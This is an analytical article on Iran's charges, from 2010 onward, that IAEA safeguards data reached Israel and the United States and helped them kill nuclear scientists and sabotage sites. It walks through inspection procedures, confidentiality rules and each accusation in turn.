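# Iran's charges that IAEA inspection data enabled sabotage and assassinations

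## What IAEA inspectors learn and who may see it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Since 2010 Iranian officials have charged that information these inspectors gathered in Iran reached Israel and the United States and helped them kill nuclear scientists and attack nuclear sites. On 10 November 2026 Iran wrote to the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and the people in it. Grossi replied two days later that the Agency would continue to strictly observe its duty of confidentiality, according to *AIEA : contenu de 8 lettres et réponses échangées entre Téhéran et Grossi* (2026), a report by Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar, on letters the Agency had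 circulated to its member states. Inspectors' access to Iranian nuclear sites is at stake in the dispute. They have not returned to any of the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, and the Agency cannot establish what has become of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The dispute is also relevant to AI, because some proposals for inspecting AI developers and data centres take the IAEA as their model.

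### From the plant to Vienna

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a state does not divert its nuclear material to weapons. In Iran they are based on a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a binding treaty that covers all the country's nuclear material. The agreement entered into force in May 1974, and the IAEA published it that year as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (INFCIRC/214). Its purpose, under Article 28, is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in good time, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely. The inspectors' main method is to audit Iran's accounts of its uranium. Seals and cameras give them grounds to trust those accounts between visits.

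The IAEA begins collecting information about an Iranian enrichment plant, where machines raise the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, before any uranium arrives. Iran must first supply design information, which under Article 43 of its agreement with the IAEA includes the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the general layout of the important equipment that handles nuclear material, and the procedures for measuring that material. Iran must report relevant modifications in advance, and inspectors may visit to compare the description with the building. The IAEA then divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and chooses where inspectors will take measurements or install cameras.

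The negotiators foresaw that a state might not want such drawings to leave the country. Under Article 8, the Agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and Iran may ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive designs on Iranian premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. A rule of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lets US operators ask for similar treatment of their own sensitive information.

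Once the plant is running, its operators record the weight of uranium and its isotopic composition for every batch. Iran sends the Agency a report on each month's changes within thirty days of the end of the month, with a note on the operations it expects, in particular the next stocktaking. After the stocktaking comes a balance, whose key figure is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − stock found at the count

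If a store started with 100 kilograms, received 20 and shipped 15, it should hold 105. If it held 104.8 at the count, the Agency would have to judge whether measurement error could explain the 0.2-kilogram gap.

Inspectors then visit the facilities. The Agency gives Iran at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other places. The notice lists the inspectors' names and the facilities they will visit. The Agency may also make some inspections unannounced. Iranian officials have the right to accompany the inspectors. The inspectors read the plant's records, make their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples and, where the detailed arrangements allow it, fix seals and install cameras.

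Seals and cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. If the seal on a container is intact a month after inspectors measured its contents, and the camera shows nobody moving it, they can rely on that measurement. If the record breaks, they must find the material and measure it again, and they may never learn what happened in the gap. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying on 18 November 2026 that the Agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium at the attacked sites for about 18 months.

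The time inspectors may spend at a plant depends on what it holds. For plants with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, Article 80 caps inspections at 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the stock or yearly throughput in "effective kilograms" (the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment). If Iran kept its whole 60 per cent stock, which The Insider, summarising an Associated Press report, puts at 440.9 kilograms, in one such plant, E would be about 159 and the formula would give roughly 378 inspector-days. But the agreement sets the cap at no less than 450, which is enough for one inspector to be inside every day of the year. People who spend that long in a plant learn how it works, including details they are not asked to record.

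Inspectors also take environmental samples, collecting traces of material from a plant that laboratories check for signs of enrichment above the declared level or of undeclared operations. In a report to the Agency's General Conference, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the Director General explained that the Agency first establishes a "baseline signature" for each plant and compares later samples with it. By June 1997 the Agency had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states. Under its internal guidelines, samples remain anonymous during analysis, so laboratory workers need not know which country a sample came from.

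The same IAEA report covers early trials of remote monitoring, in which cameras, seals and sensors send data to inspectors by telephone or satellite. One trial took place at a fuel store in Switzerland and another at a store of highly enriched uranium in the United States. Remote monitoring reduces the number of visits inspectors have to make, but the data must be protected during transmission.

### Which records would help an attacker

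Targeting information means facts that help an attacker find, enter or hit a site, or identify a person. The treaty texts do not classify safeguards records by whether they contain such information, so the table below is a judgement based on what each record must contain or would ordinarily show.

| Record | Targeting information |
|---|---|
| Design information | Location, general layout and the position of important equipment |
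| Site declaration under the Additional Protocol | A map of the site and the use of each building |
| Material accounts | Which area holds which material, how much of it, and when the next stocktaking is due |
| Seals | Almost none: a seal reveals only whether someone has opened a container |
| Camera recordings | Movements and working routines in view, and the faces of staff who pass |
| Environmental samples | Almost none: the results concern what the plant has processed |
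| Inspector's report and notes | Potentially anything the inspector saw, including entrances, power supply and people |
| Director General's report to the Board | Quantities and the status of each plant, with some operating detail |

Two of the items that worry Iran most, electrical supply and staff, are largely absent from the formal requirements. The Article 43 list covers equipment that uses, produces or processes nuclear material, so it does not include electrical supply, although an inspector walking through a plant may well notice where the power comes in. Iran has to supply a business address and explain which part of the organisation is responsible for the nuclear material accounts, but the agreement does not require a list of staff. Inspectors do meet the officials who escort them and the operators who keep the accounts, and over several years they could work out fairly well who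 matters at a plant. They would not learn a scientist's home address or route to work from these records.

Inspection data on the location of a large above-ground plant is of limited use to an attacker, because satellites can already see the plant. Details of a building's interior, or the exact position of a buried hall, are much more useful. The Agency also has little to leak about some sites. In its November 2026 report, it acknowledged that it did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, The Times of Israel reported. Iran had declared the plant in 2025, and inspectors were due there on 13 June of that year, the day the bombing began.

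### The confidentiality rules

The broadest rule is Article VII.F of the Agency's Statute, its founding treaty. It bars the Director General and staff from taking instructions from outside the Agency and from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. Under the Agency's staff regulations, the duty of confidentiality continues after an employee leaves. Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021), quoted Article VII.F at length while reporting an Iranian spokesman's objection to detailed Agency reports.

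The more exact rule for safeguards is paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the IAEA's template for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Article 5 of INFCIRC/214 is the matching provision for Iran. The Agency must take every precaution to protect confidential information, and it may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns in carrying out the agreement. However, it may give specific information to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the Agency, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, only to the extent that the Agency's own responsibilities require. The Board may also decide to publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree. Under an older safeguards text, in a collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), staff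 could pass confidential information only to the Director General and to colleagues he had authorised to have it.

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, often at short notice. In return, the Agency must give sensitive information more protection. Article 15 requires it to maintain a "stringent regime" that includes principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access, in which it and the Agency agree to limit what inspectors see at a sensitive place, provided the inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from January 2016 until the restrictions of 2021.

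The IAEA's confidentiality regime took shape in 1997. The Board broadly endorsed a first version that March but wanted it strengthened, and later adopted a supplement on which a group of experts had advised. Iran interpreted both documents in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). It drew particular attention to a provision that lets a state ask the Agency to classify a document as safeguards-confidential, after which the Agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. Safeguards-confidential information is generally information that a state provides or inspectors observe, and that the Agency must protect from disclosure.

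Under Article 22 of its safeguards agreement, Iran can take most disputes about the agreement's application to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. Iran would presumably have to show how a particular piece of information had left the Agency. This would be difficult even if its suspicion were correct, because it cannot search the Agency's files.

### Who reads what

Within the Agency, information becomes less detailed as it moves up to senior officials. States address their Additional Protocol declarations to the director of one of three operations divisions, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). In the process the IAEA described in 1997, the operations divisions also wrote the evaluation of each state, with help from support divisions. A committee consisting mainly of division directors reviewed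 the evaluation and sent recommendations to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. Senior officials might therefore read a conclusion about a plant without seeing its drawings, while the inspectors and analysts who dealt with the country every week had the most complete information.

Under Article 90, the Agency must inform Iran of the results of inspections and the conclusions drawn from them. The Board, which includes the United States, receives the Director General's reports. These give quantities of uranium and describe the Agency's access. They are much less useful to an attacker than the design files, but they circulate widely. Iran complained in the 2021 letter to the IAEA that the Agency distributed the reports through a website, GovAtom, to more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including people who had left their missions but still had active accounts. If that description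 is right, Israel, as a member of the Agency, could read them without spying. Reports on Iran also go to the United Nations Security Council, which has issued at least one, IAEA (2014), as its own document. The press often obtains the reports immediately. Associated Press journalists read the confidential report of November 2026 on the day the Agency sent it out.

Iran began objecting to this before the killings. In September 2005 it asked the Agency to take into account the threat of armed attack on its nuclear facilities, and protested that Western media obtained the Director General's reports before the Board met. It repeated the complaint about technical detail in a note published by IRNA (2014). By 2021 it was objecting that the reports gave amounts of nuclear material to the gram and details of how plants were built and run. It wanted the Agency to mark every such report "confidential",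 send it only to Board members, and consider a standing commission on confidentiality like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

Iran has a reasonable textual case against publication, because Article 5 requires the consent of the states concerned even for summarised information. Its case against detail in reports to the Board is weaker. Under Article 19 the Board has to decide whether the Agency can verify that no diversion has taken place, and it could hardly do so without figures. The harder problem is that Article 5 binds the Agency but places no duty of silence on the governments that receive its reports. Iran argues that they share the duty, but it infers this from their membership.

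### The right to refuse an inspector

Iran has more control over who comes in, through inspector designation, the procedure by which a state accepts or rejects individual inspectors. Under Article 85 of the IAEA agreement, the Director General sends Iran each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and Iran has thirty days to reply. Under Article 9, Iran may object then or at any later time, and the Agency must propose someone else. The agreement does not require Iran to give a reason. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board, which may take "appropriate action".

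A government that believes an inspector is working for a foreign service can quickly have him removed from its list of designated inspectors without proving anything. It can also remove an inspector for being good at the job, and the Agency would have trouble telling the two motives apart from a single refusal. But designation controls only who enters the plant, and Iran has no comparable say over the analysts in Vienna who work with the data or the diplomats who read the resulting reports.

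### Intelligence from member states

The Agency also receives information from governments hostile to the state under inspection. Article VIII of the IAEA Statute invites members to supply any information they judge would be helpful. The Director General's November 2011 report on Iran drew on material from more than ten member states, some of it about the foreign travel of people whom those states linked to weapons research. Under the Additional Protocol, the Agency also compares a state's declarations with information from other sources, and the IAEA guidelines give procurement as an example. Iran argued in the IAEA's *Communication dated 5 March 2014* (2014) that holding open-source information does not entitle the Agency to demand answers or access beyond the safeguards agreement.

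The Agency has good reason to accept tips from governments, since a state that is hiding a plant will not declare it. But a tip can also benefit the government that supplies it. After a government passes on a tip about a building, the Agency questions Iran or asks to visit, and some of the result appears in a report to the Board. The government can then see whether its information was sound, without anyone at the Agency having broken a rule. Because information moves in both directions, any later leak is also hard to trace. If Israel or the United States knows about a site or a scientist that also appears in the Agency's files, it may have learned this from the files, or it may have given the Agency the information in the first place.

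## 2010 to 2012: the first killings and the first charges against inspectors

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists with ties to Iran's nuclear programme and wounded a fifth. Most of Iran's early charges against the Agency date from these two years and the months after them. One official claimed that there were spies among the inspectors, and another claimed that the Agency had published scientists' names. Others suspected that a man had been targeted for assassination because he had met with inspectors, or that the Director General was passing secrets to Israel.

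### The five attacks

Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a physics professor at Tehran University, died on 12 January 2010 when a motorcycle packed with explosives blew up near him. On 29 November 2010 a bomb killed Majid Shahriari, and another bomb elsewhere in the capital wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. In July 2011 two gunmen on a motorcycle shot Darioush Rezaeinejad dead outside his daughter's kindergarten. On 11 January 2012 a motorcyclist attached a magnetic bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a 32-year-old chemical engineer at the Natanz enrichment plant, and the explosion killed him and his driver. Most of these details come from *Iran says continuous scientists' assassination, sign of U.S., Zionist plots* (Iranian Students' News Agency, 2012) and *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, ABC News, 2011).

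Iran usually blamed some combination of Israel's Mossad, the CIA and Britain's MI6. The United States denied any part in the killings, and an Israeli minister called the charge over Ahmadi Roshan "completely baseless". A former senior intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that people in intelligence usually assumed Israel was responsible, although the Israelis would never confirm it. Even if that assumption was correct, it does not show where the killers got their information.

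Iranian officials do not appear to have accused the Agency in the days after Ali-Mohammadi's death or Rezaeinejad's. In November 2011, state media again blamed Western intelligence for the 2010 attacks but did not mention Rezaeinejad.

### The refusal of two inspectors

Iran acted against individual inspectors before it publicly called any of them spies. On 10 June 2010 the Agency received a letter in which Iran objected to the designation of two inspectors. Iran did not have to give a reason, but it cited "false and wrong statements" in a report that Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, had issued on 31 May.

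The dispute was about a laboratory in Tehran. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*, someone there, presumably an Iranian technician, told inspectors in January 2010 that the laboratory was researching pyroprocessing, a high-temperature technique, to make uranium metal. When the inspectors returned in April, the equipment was gone. Iran denied that anyone had conducted such experiments or removed equipment.

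Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also complained that the two inspectors had leaked information before it was officially announced, according to Daily News Egypt's *Iran bars two UN nuclear inspectors*. Someone had certainly disclosed information about the laboratory, because the Associated Press wrote about it that May. But the AP cited unnamed diplomats, according to Fox News, and diplomats from every member state could read the Director General's reports.

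The IAEA said in a short statement, *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), that it had full confidence in both inspectors and stood by its report. It later complained to the Board that the loss of two people who knew Iran's sensitive facilities "detracts from" its ability to apply safeguards. Iran's stated reasons concerned what the inspectors had reported and whom they had told. Neither reason involved an allegation that they worked for a foreign service or had anything to do with Ali-Mohammadi's death five months earlier.

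### Moslehi's claim about spies

On 4 December 2010, five days after the attacks on Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani, Iran's intelligence minister, Heidar Moslehi, said on state television that the people the Agency sent as "so-called inspectors" included "spies from intelligence services", and that the Agency must answer for them. He gave no names, dates or details, according to an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

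Moslehi also accused Mossad, the CIA and MI6 of carrying out the attacks. In the remarks the Associated Press quoted, he complained that inspectors were gathering intelligence on Iran's nuclear activities, but he did not claim that an inspector had supplied information about either victim.

Moslehi spoke two days before Iran was due to meet world powers in Geneva. That same week, Tehran was irritated by an Agency report in which Amano put the number of working centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) lower than outsiders had believed. Iranian officials replied that the Agency should inspect the plants and keep the figures to itself. Moslehi may have had evidence he preferred not to show, as intelligence ministers often do, but the charge as he stated it gave the Agency nothing to investigate. Iran could have refused any inspector it suspected, as it had in June.

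### Did the Agency publish the victims' names?

On 8 November 2011 Amano sent the Board a report with a long annex on possible weapons research in Iran. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, then wrote to him that the Agency had released the names of Iranian scientists and so made them targets for assassination by terrorist groups, Israel and American intelligence. He called this a breach of the Agency's own rules. He also reserved Iran's right to seek damages from the IAEA for any resulting injuries, The Jewish Chronicle reported. The Agency declined to comment when ABC News asked about the letter.

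The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) names one Iranian scientist as a participant in suspected weapons work, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom it describes as the executive officer of a programme called the AMAD Plan. It mentions Abbasi-Davani only as the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, a public post in which he had exchanged letters with Amano. It does not name the four men who were killed.

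Four of the five victims had already been attacked when Amano issued the report, so it cannot have helped anyone find them. The fifth, Ahmadi Roshan, died later.

Ramin Mehmanparast, the foreign ministry's spokesman, made a different version of the charge in January 2012. He saw a direct link between the killings and the appearance of Iranian scientists' names in resolutions. In March 2007 the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1747, which extended its sanctions to more people involved in Iran's nuclear work (United Nations, *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo*, 2007). One of them was Abbasi-Davani, whom the UN Security Council (2012) described as a senior defence ministry scientist with links to the Institute of Applied Physics.

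| Scientist | Attack | In the text of the November 2011 IAEA report | On the UN sanctions list before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali-Mohammadi | January 2010, killed | No | No listing reported |
| Shahriari | November 2010, killed | No | No listing reported |
| Abbasi-Davani | November 2010, wounded | Only as head of the atomic energy organisation, a year after the attack | Yes, from March 2007 |
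| Rezaeinejad | July 2011, killed | No | No listing reported |
| Ahmadi Roshan | January 2012, killed | No | No |

Mehmanparast's charge therefore had some basis in Abbasi-Davani's case. Anyone looking for a senior Iranian nuclear scientist could have found his name on a public list for more than three and a half years before the bomb. But the Security Council publishes that list, and France, Germany and Britain had submitted the resolution. His entry would also have been of limited use in carrying out an attack. A later edition (UN Security Council, 2025) gives two possible birth years, his birthplace and the name of a close colleague, Fakhrizadeh, but no address.

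Soltanieh's complaint still has some force for people who were not attacked in these years. The Agency told the Board that Fakhrizadeh had moved his office in February 2011 from a university in Tehran to an adjacent site, which it named. This comes close to targeting information. The Agency also mentioned two researchers who had presented a paper on fast-acting detonators in 2005. It left out their names but gave their institutions, and a reader with the conference proceedings could probably have identified them. The Board made the document public on 18 November, although much of it had already reached the press. Before the Board met, Soltanieh had asked Amano to release nothing until the Agency had finished its inquiries.

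A member state had given the Agency the detail about Fakhrizadeh's office. The Agency's documents on the alleged weapons studies, over a thousand pages, had also come from a member state, and in 2008 Iran confirmed that some of the names in them were genuine. At least one government therefore had those names before the Agency did, so a victim's name in the Agency's files would not show that the killers had learned it from the Agency.

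### The claim that Ahmadi Roshan had met inspectors

The day after Ahmadi Roshan's death, ISNA reported that he had recently met IAEA inspectors. In the same report, Mehmanparast called on international organisations, particularly the IAEA, to take a clear position on the killing, and said that failing to react seriously would prove they were behind it. Silence would be poor evidence of this, since an organisation might keep quiet for many reasons. Within days, Mehmanparast was blaming those who had disclosed scientists' names, according to ISNA's *Iran blames countries disclose names of scientists* (2012).

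Iran took the charge to the Security Council on 19 January. Eshagh Al Habib, its deputy ambassador to the United Nations, spoke of a "high suspicion" that the killers had used information from UN bodies. RFE/RL quoted him as naming two sources, the Council's sanctions list and the Agency's interviews with Iranian scientists. He argued that Ahmadi Roshan's recent meeting with inspectors indicated that UN agencies might have played a role in leaking information. (Democracy Now!'s *Iran: Scientist Assassins May Have Used U.N. Info* (2012) attributes the speech to his superior, Mohammad Khazaee.)

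The Agency's spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, replied the next day in an email quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012): "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The newspaper also reported that Ahmadi Roshan was not on the Council's sanctions list, which refutes the half of Al Habib's argument that relied on that list.

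The other half is harder to judge, because Tudor's answer and the Iranian claim could both be true, or nearly so. Inspectors were at the main Natanz plant between 15 October and 8 November 2011 for its annual stocktaking, and a manager there could easily have spoken to some of them without anyone at headquarters recognising his name two months later. The two sides could have compared visit records to see who had met whom, but neither is known to have published any.

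If he did meet inspectors, they would have known his face and perhaps his job, but so would many other people. ISNA described him as the plant's deputy for marketing. If his job involved dealing with suppliers, people outside Iran could have known him through business. Al Habib did not explain why an inspector was a more likely source of the leak than any of these other people.

Iran's representative in Vienna, Soltanieh, was more restrained that week. On 17 January he wrote to the chairman of the Board, Gianni Ghisi, to condemn the killing and ask for concrete measures to prevent attacks on nuclear scientists. His letter, circulated as the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), does not accuse the Agency or its inspectors. Senior IAEA officials were due in Tehran at the end of the month for talks on the suspected weapons research.

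### The power lines to Fordow

Abbasi-Davani, who had survived one of the bombs, made the most detailed charge of the period in a speech to the Agency's General Conference in Vienna on 17 September 2012. He had become head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months after the attempt on his life. He spoke about Fordow, an enrichment plant under about 80 metres of rock and soil near the city of Qom. Iran had renamed the plant after Ali-Mohammadi.

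The text of the speech, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (2012), says that on Friday 17 August someone used explosives to cut the power lines from Qom to Fordow, and that early the next morning an Agency inspector asked to make an unannounced inspection. Abbasi-Davani asked, "Does this visit have any connection to that detonation?" He then asked who else could get into the complex so quickly to record and report what had failed. He said the same thing had happened to the lines that supply Natanz, but gave no date.

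Abbasi-Davani was implying that the inspector had come to find out for the saboteurs whether the attack had worked. A centrifuge spins extremely fast, and losing power suddenly can wreck it, so anyone who cut the power lines would have wanted to know how many machines had broken. The machines were too deep underground for satellites to show this, but an inspector in the hall could have counted the broken ones. Abbasi-Davani did not suggest that inspectors had helped anyone find the lines, and an attacker would hardly have needed their help if the lines ran above ground.

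This gives a possible motive, but he offered no evidence beyond the timing, which is also consistent with an ordinary check before the report on Fordow that the Agency issued later that month. He did not say whether Iran had let the inspector in, whether the plant had lost power or whether any centrifuges had failed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* noted that Iran was not believed to have mentioned the incident before.

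His question about who could report on the plant may also have had another answer. The *Sunday Times*, citing unnamed Western intelligence sources, reported that the Revolutionary Guards had found an electronic monitoring device near Fordow in August. If the report was true, somebody was already watching the site by other means. The Jerusalem Post repeated the story in *Iran: IAEA passing nuclear secrets to J'lem* but could not verify it.

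The second complaint from Abbasi-Davani, Iran's nuclear chief, was better founded. He said that after a cyberattack or the sabotage of vacuum equipment, the Agency reported the number of centrifuges and the exact amount of enriched uranium "truthfully and with absolute honesty", and saboteurs could then see the results. He was objecting to the figures because they were accurate, whereas in 2010 Iran had refused two inspectors over statements that it called false.

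The Agency's reports contain information of this kind. In November 2010, the月 month in which the Stuxnet computer worm briefly stopped enrichment in Iran, the Agency reported fewer working centrifuges than outsiders had expected. Whoever released the worm could have used that figure to judge its effect. A year later the Agency told the Board that, according to Iran, 37 groups of centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, 6,208 machines in all, were being fed with uranium. In the same document it said that Fordow's main power supply was now connected. Such figures could be obtained without spying, because the Agency sent them to the Board and the Board then released them.

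Abbasi-Davani said that on 20 May 2012 he had raised the problem with Amano and two of his deputies, shown them a device with explosives inside, and asked them not to publish such detail again. He complained that the latest report was even more precise. He also claimed that those planning attacks had learned from the Agency's reports that they were failing. This was a boast, but it fits his complaint, since attackers can also use a report showing that their method has failed.

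In his most quoted remark, which was vaguer, he said that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have got into the Agency and might be covertly making decisions there. He seems to have meant people on the inside rather than hackers, though hackers did steal some Agency data later that year. He made no direct accusation, adding that Iran presumed everyone innocent until proven at fault.

The Agency does not appear to have answered the speech in public, but Western diplomats did, dismissing the allegations as an attempt to distract from a site that the Agency wanted to visit because it suspected weapons research there. The diplomats may have been right about Iran's motive, but they did not address the point about the figures.

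### Amano's trips to Israel

Six days after the speech, Javad Jahangirzadeh, a member of the Iranian parliament's presiding board, accused Amano himself. He told the state news agency that Amano had asked Israeli officials for their views on Iran's nuclear work during "repeated trips to Tel Aviv", and that these trips indicated Iran's information had reached Israel. The Jerusalem Post reported that he also said inspectors had in some cases spied for Israel and the United States, but its report gives no example. The Agency was not immediately available for comment.

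The Deccan Herald reported that, according to records, Amano had visited Israel only once as Director General, in August 2010. The repeated trips on which Jahangirzadeh based his conclusion had therefore not taken place. Amano had also visited Tehran as recently as May 2012. A single visit to a member state is little evidence of what he discussed there, and he would have been an unlikely courier, because inspectors and analysts several levels below him had the most detailed information about Iranian plants.

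Jahangirzadeh also warned that Amano would bear all the responsibility if the Agency's conduct led Iran to cut its cooperation. At the time, the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, decided such matters rather than parliament.

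## 2015 to 2024: sabotage, a new law and the removal of cameras

Jahangirzadeh's 2012 warning had no effect for several years. In July 2015 Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and far more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, in return for sanctions relief. By the end of 2023 Iran had withdrawn most of the extra access. Its officials mostly cited sanctions and votes in Vienna, but in a dispute over four cameras at a workshop in Karaj they also suggested that attackers had used the Agency's equipment.

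### What the 2015 deal added

The extra monitoring began on 16 January 2016. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, was to seek parliament's ratification by 2023. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked. They also monitored Iran's stored centrifuges, tracked its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and used instruments to measure enrichment levels as the plants ran. Iran also applied "modified Code 3.1", which requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant.

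The deal also gave the Agency access to workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors had no routine reason to visit these workshops under ordinary safeguards, which track nuclear material, because they contain no uranium. One workshop, in the TESA complex at Karaj, west of Tehran, made rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints between them). The Agency installed four cameras in this workshop.

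President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year, then began to drop them, and had exceeded most of them by January 2020. Even then it promised to cooperate with the Agency "as in the past", according to the IAEA's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2021). The inspectors kept their additional access for another thirteen months.

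### The stolen archive and the undeclared sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's records of its past nuclear weapons research. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented them on television on 30 April, eight days before Trump's announcement. He named Fakhrizadeh as the head of the work, as the Agency had in 2011. That September he told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in another warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of Tehran.

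Inspectors later found uranium particles at Turquzabad and other places that Iran had never declared. By November 2021 the Agency was asking about four locations. Davenport's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021) reported that the material at three of them appeared to date from around 2003. In June 2022 Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no "technically credible" explanation for the particles at three sites, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, according to Iran International's *In Latest Nuclear Twist, Iran Further Restricts UN Monitoring* (2022).

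Iranian officials, who in 2012 had accused the Agency of passing Iranian secrets to Israel, now accused it of acting on material from Israel in raising these questions. In a note circulated as the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 5 de junio de 2023* (2023), Iran said that the matter of the three sites began with information Israel had invented. Two years later, according to Iran Daily's *Israel behind 'sabotage, contamination' in disputed sites*, Iran's atomic energy organisation said the data came from "an archenemy of Iran" that was responsible for sabotage and for the assassination of nuclear scientists.

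Israel had an interest in the outcome, but a source's hostility does not explain why a sample contains uranium. The Agency also had its own evidence. In September 2021 it gave Iran graphics based on commercial satellite images that contradicted Iran's account of one site, according to an IAEA (2021) report on Iran's safeguards agreement.

Iran answered that someone had planted the particles. Israel Hayom's *Iran accuses 'Zionist agents' of planting uranium particles at its nuclear facilities* reported in June 2022 that Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, blamed "Zionist agents". In its more cautious note of 2023, Iran said it had looked for a technical reason for the particles and found none, so sabotage was a reasonable possibility. It offered no evidence of an intruder. Iran also supplied explanations for the particles at Marivan, and by May 2023 the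 Agency had no further questions about them, although it still believed that Iran had once carried out explosive tests at the site.

Grossi visited Israel shortly before the Board met in June 2022. Iranian state television's English channel accused him and the Israeli prime minister of "collusion", much as Jahangirzadeh had accused Amano ten years earlier. Mohammad-Javad Larijani, an adviser to the Supreme Leader, called on parliament to limit Grossi's access to Iranian sites.

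### Four attacks in twelve months

An explosion wrecked a building for assembling centrifuges at Natanz on 2 July 2020. On 27 November attackers killed Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. Saboteurs struck Natanz again on 11 April 2021, hitting the main enrichment plant, and six days later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. An attack on the workshop at Karaj followed on 23 June. Iran blamed Israel for all four attacks.

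In its official complaint over these attacks, Iran mainly objected that the Agency had not condemned three acts of sabotage, even for the sake of its own equipment and its inspectors' safety. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, made this protest in *Ambassador Gharibabadi's comments on the IAEA DG Sep 26 report on cameras* (2021), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The complaint is separate from the charge that inspectors leaked information.

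Soltanieh's objection to naming scientists seems stronger after Fakhrizadeh's death than it did in 2011. But by 2020 the Agency's published details about Fakhrizadeh were nine years old, and Netanyahu had since named him before a worldwide audience. An attacker would not have learned from either source which road he would take on the Friday he was killed.

The April 2021 attack led Iran to restrict inspectors, citing safety and security. The Agency's September 2021 report recorded that, for a limited period, Iran kept them out of the area between the cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) at the damaged plant. By November the two sides had agreed on another way of checking the machines. Abbasi-Davani's 2012 complaint that saboteurs learn the results of their work from the Agency would have applied here, but Iran is not known to have repeated it.

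### The law of December 2020

Five days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law called the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests. The Guardian Council, a panel of jurists and scholars that can veto legislation, approved it after extending the deadline for lifting oil and banking sanctions from one month to two, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. The law entered into force on 25 December. Its main orders, from the English text in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, published by an Iranian-American advocacy group, were these:

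| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Produce and store at least 120 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium a year | Begin immediately |
| Raise monthly output of enriched uranium by at least 500 kilograms | Begin immediately |
| Start enriching with at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, an advanced model | Three months |
| Start work with at least 164 IR-6 centrifuges, and increase them to 1,000 | Three months, then one year |
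| Open a uranium metal plant at Isfahan | Five months |
| Stop inspections beyond the safeguards agreement, unless other countries restore banking relations and oil trade | Two months |

Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties. Inspectors could stay in the country because the law did not affect their rights under the safeguards agreement.

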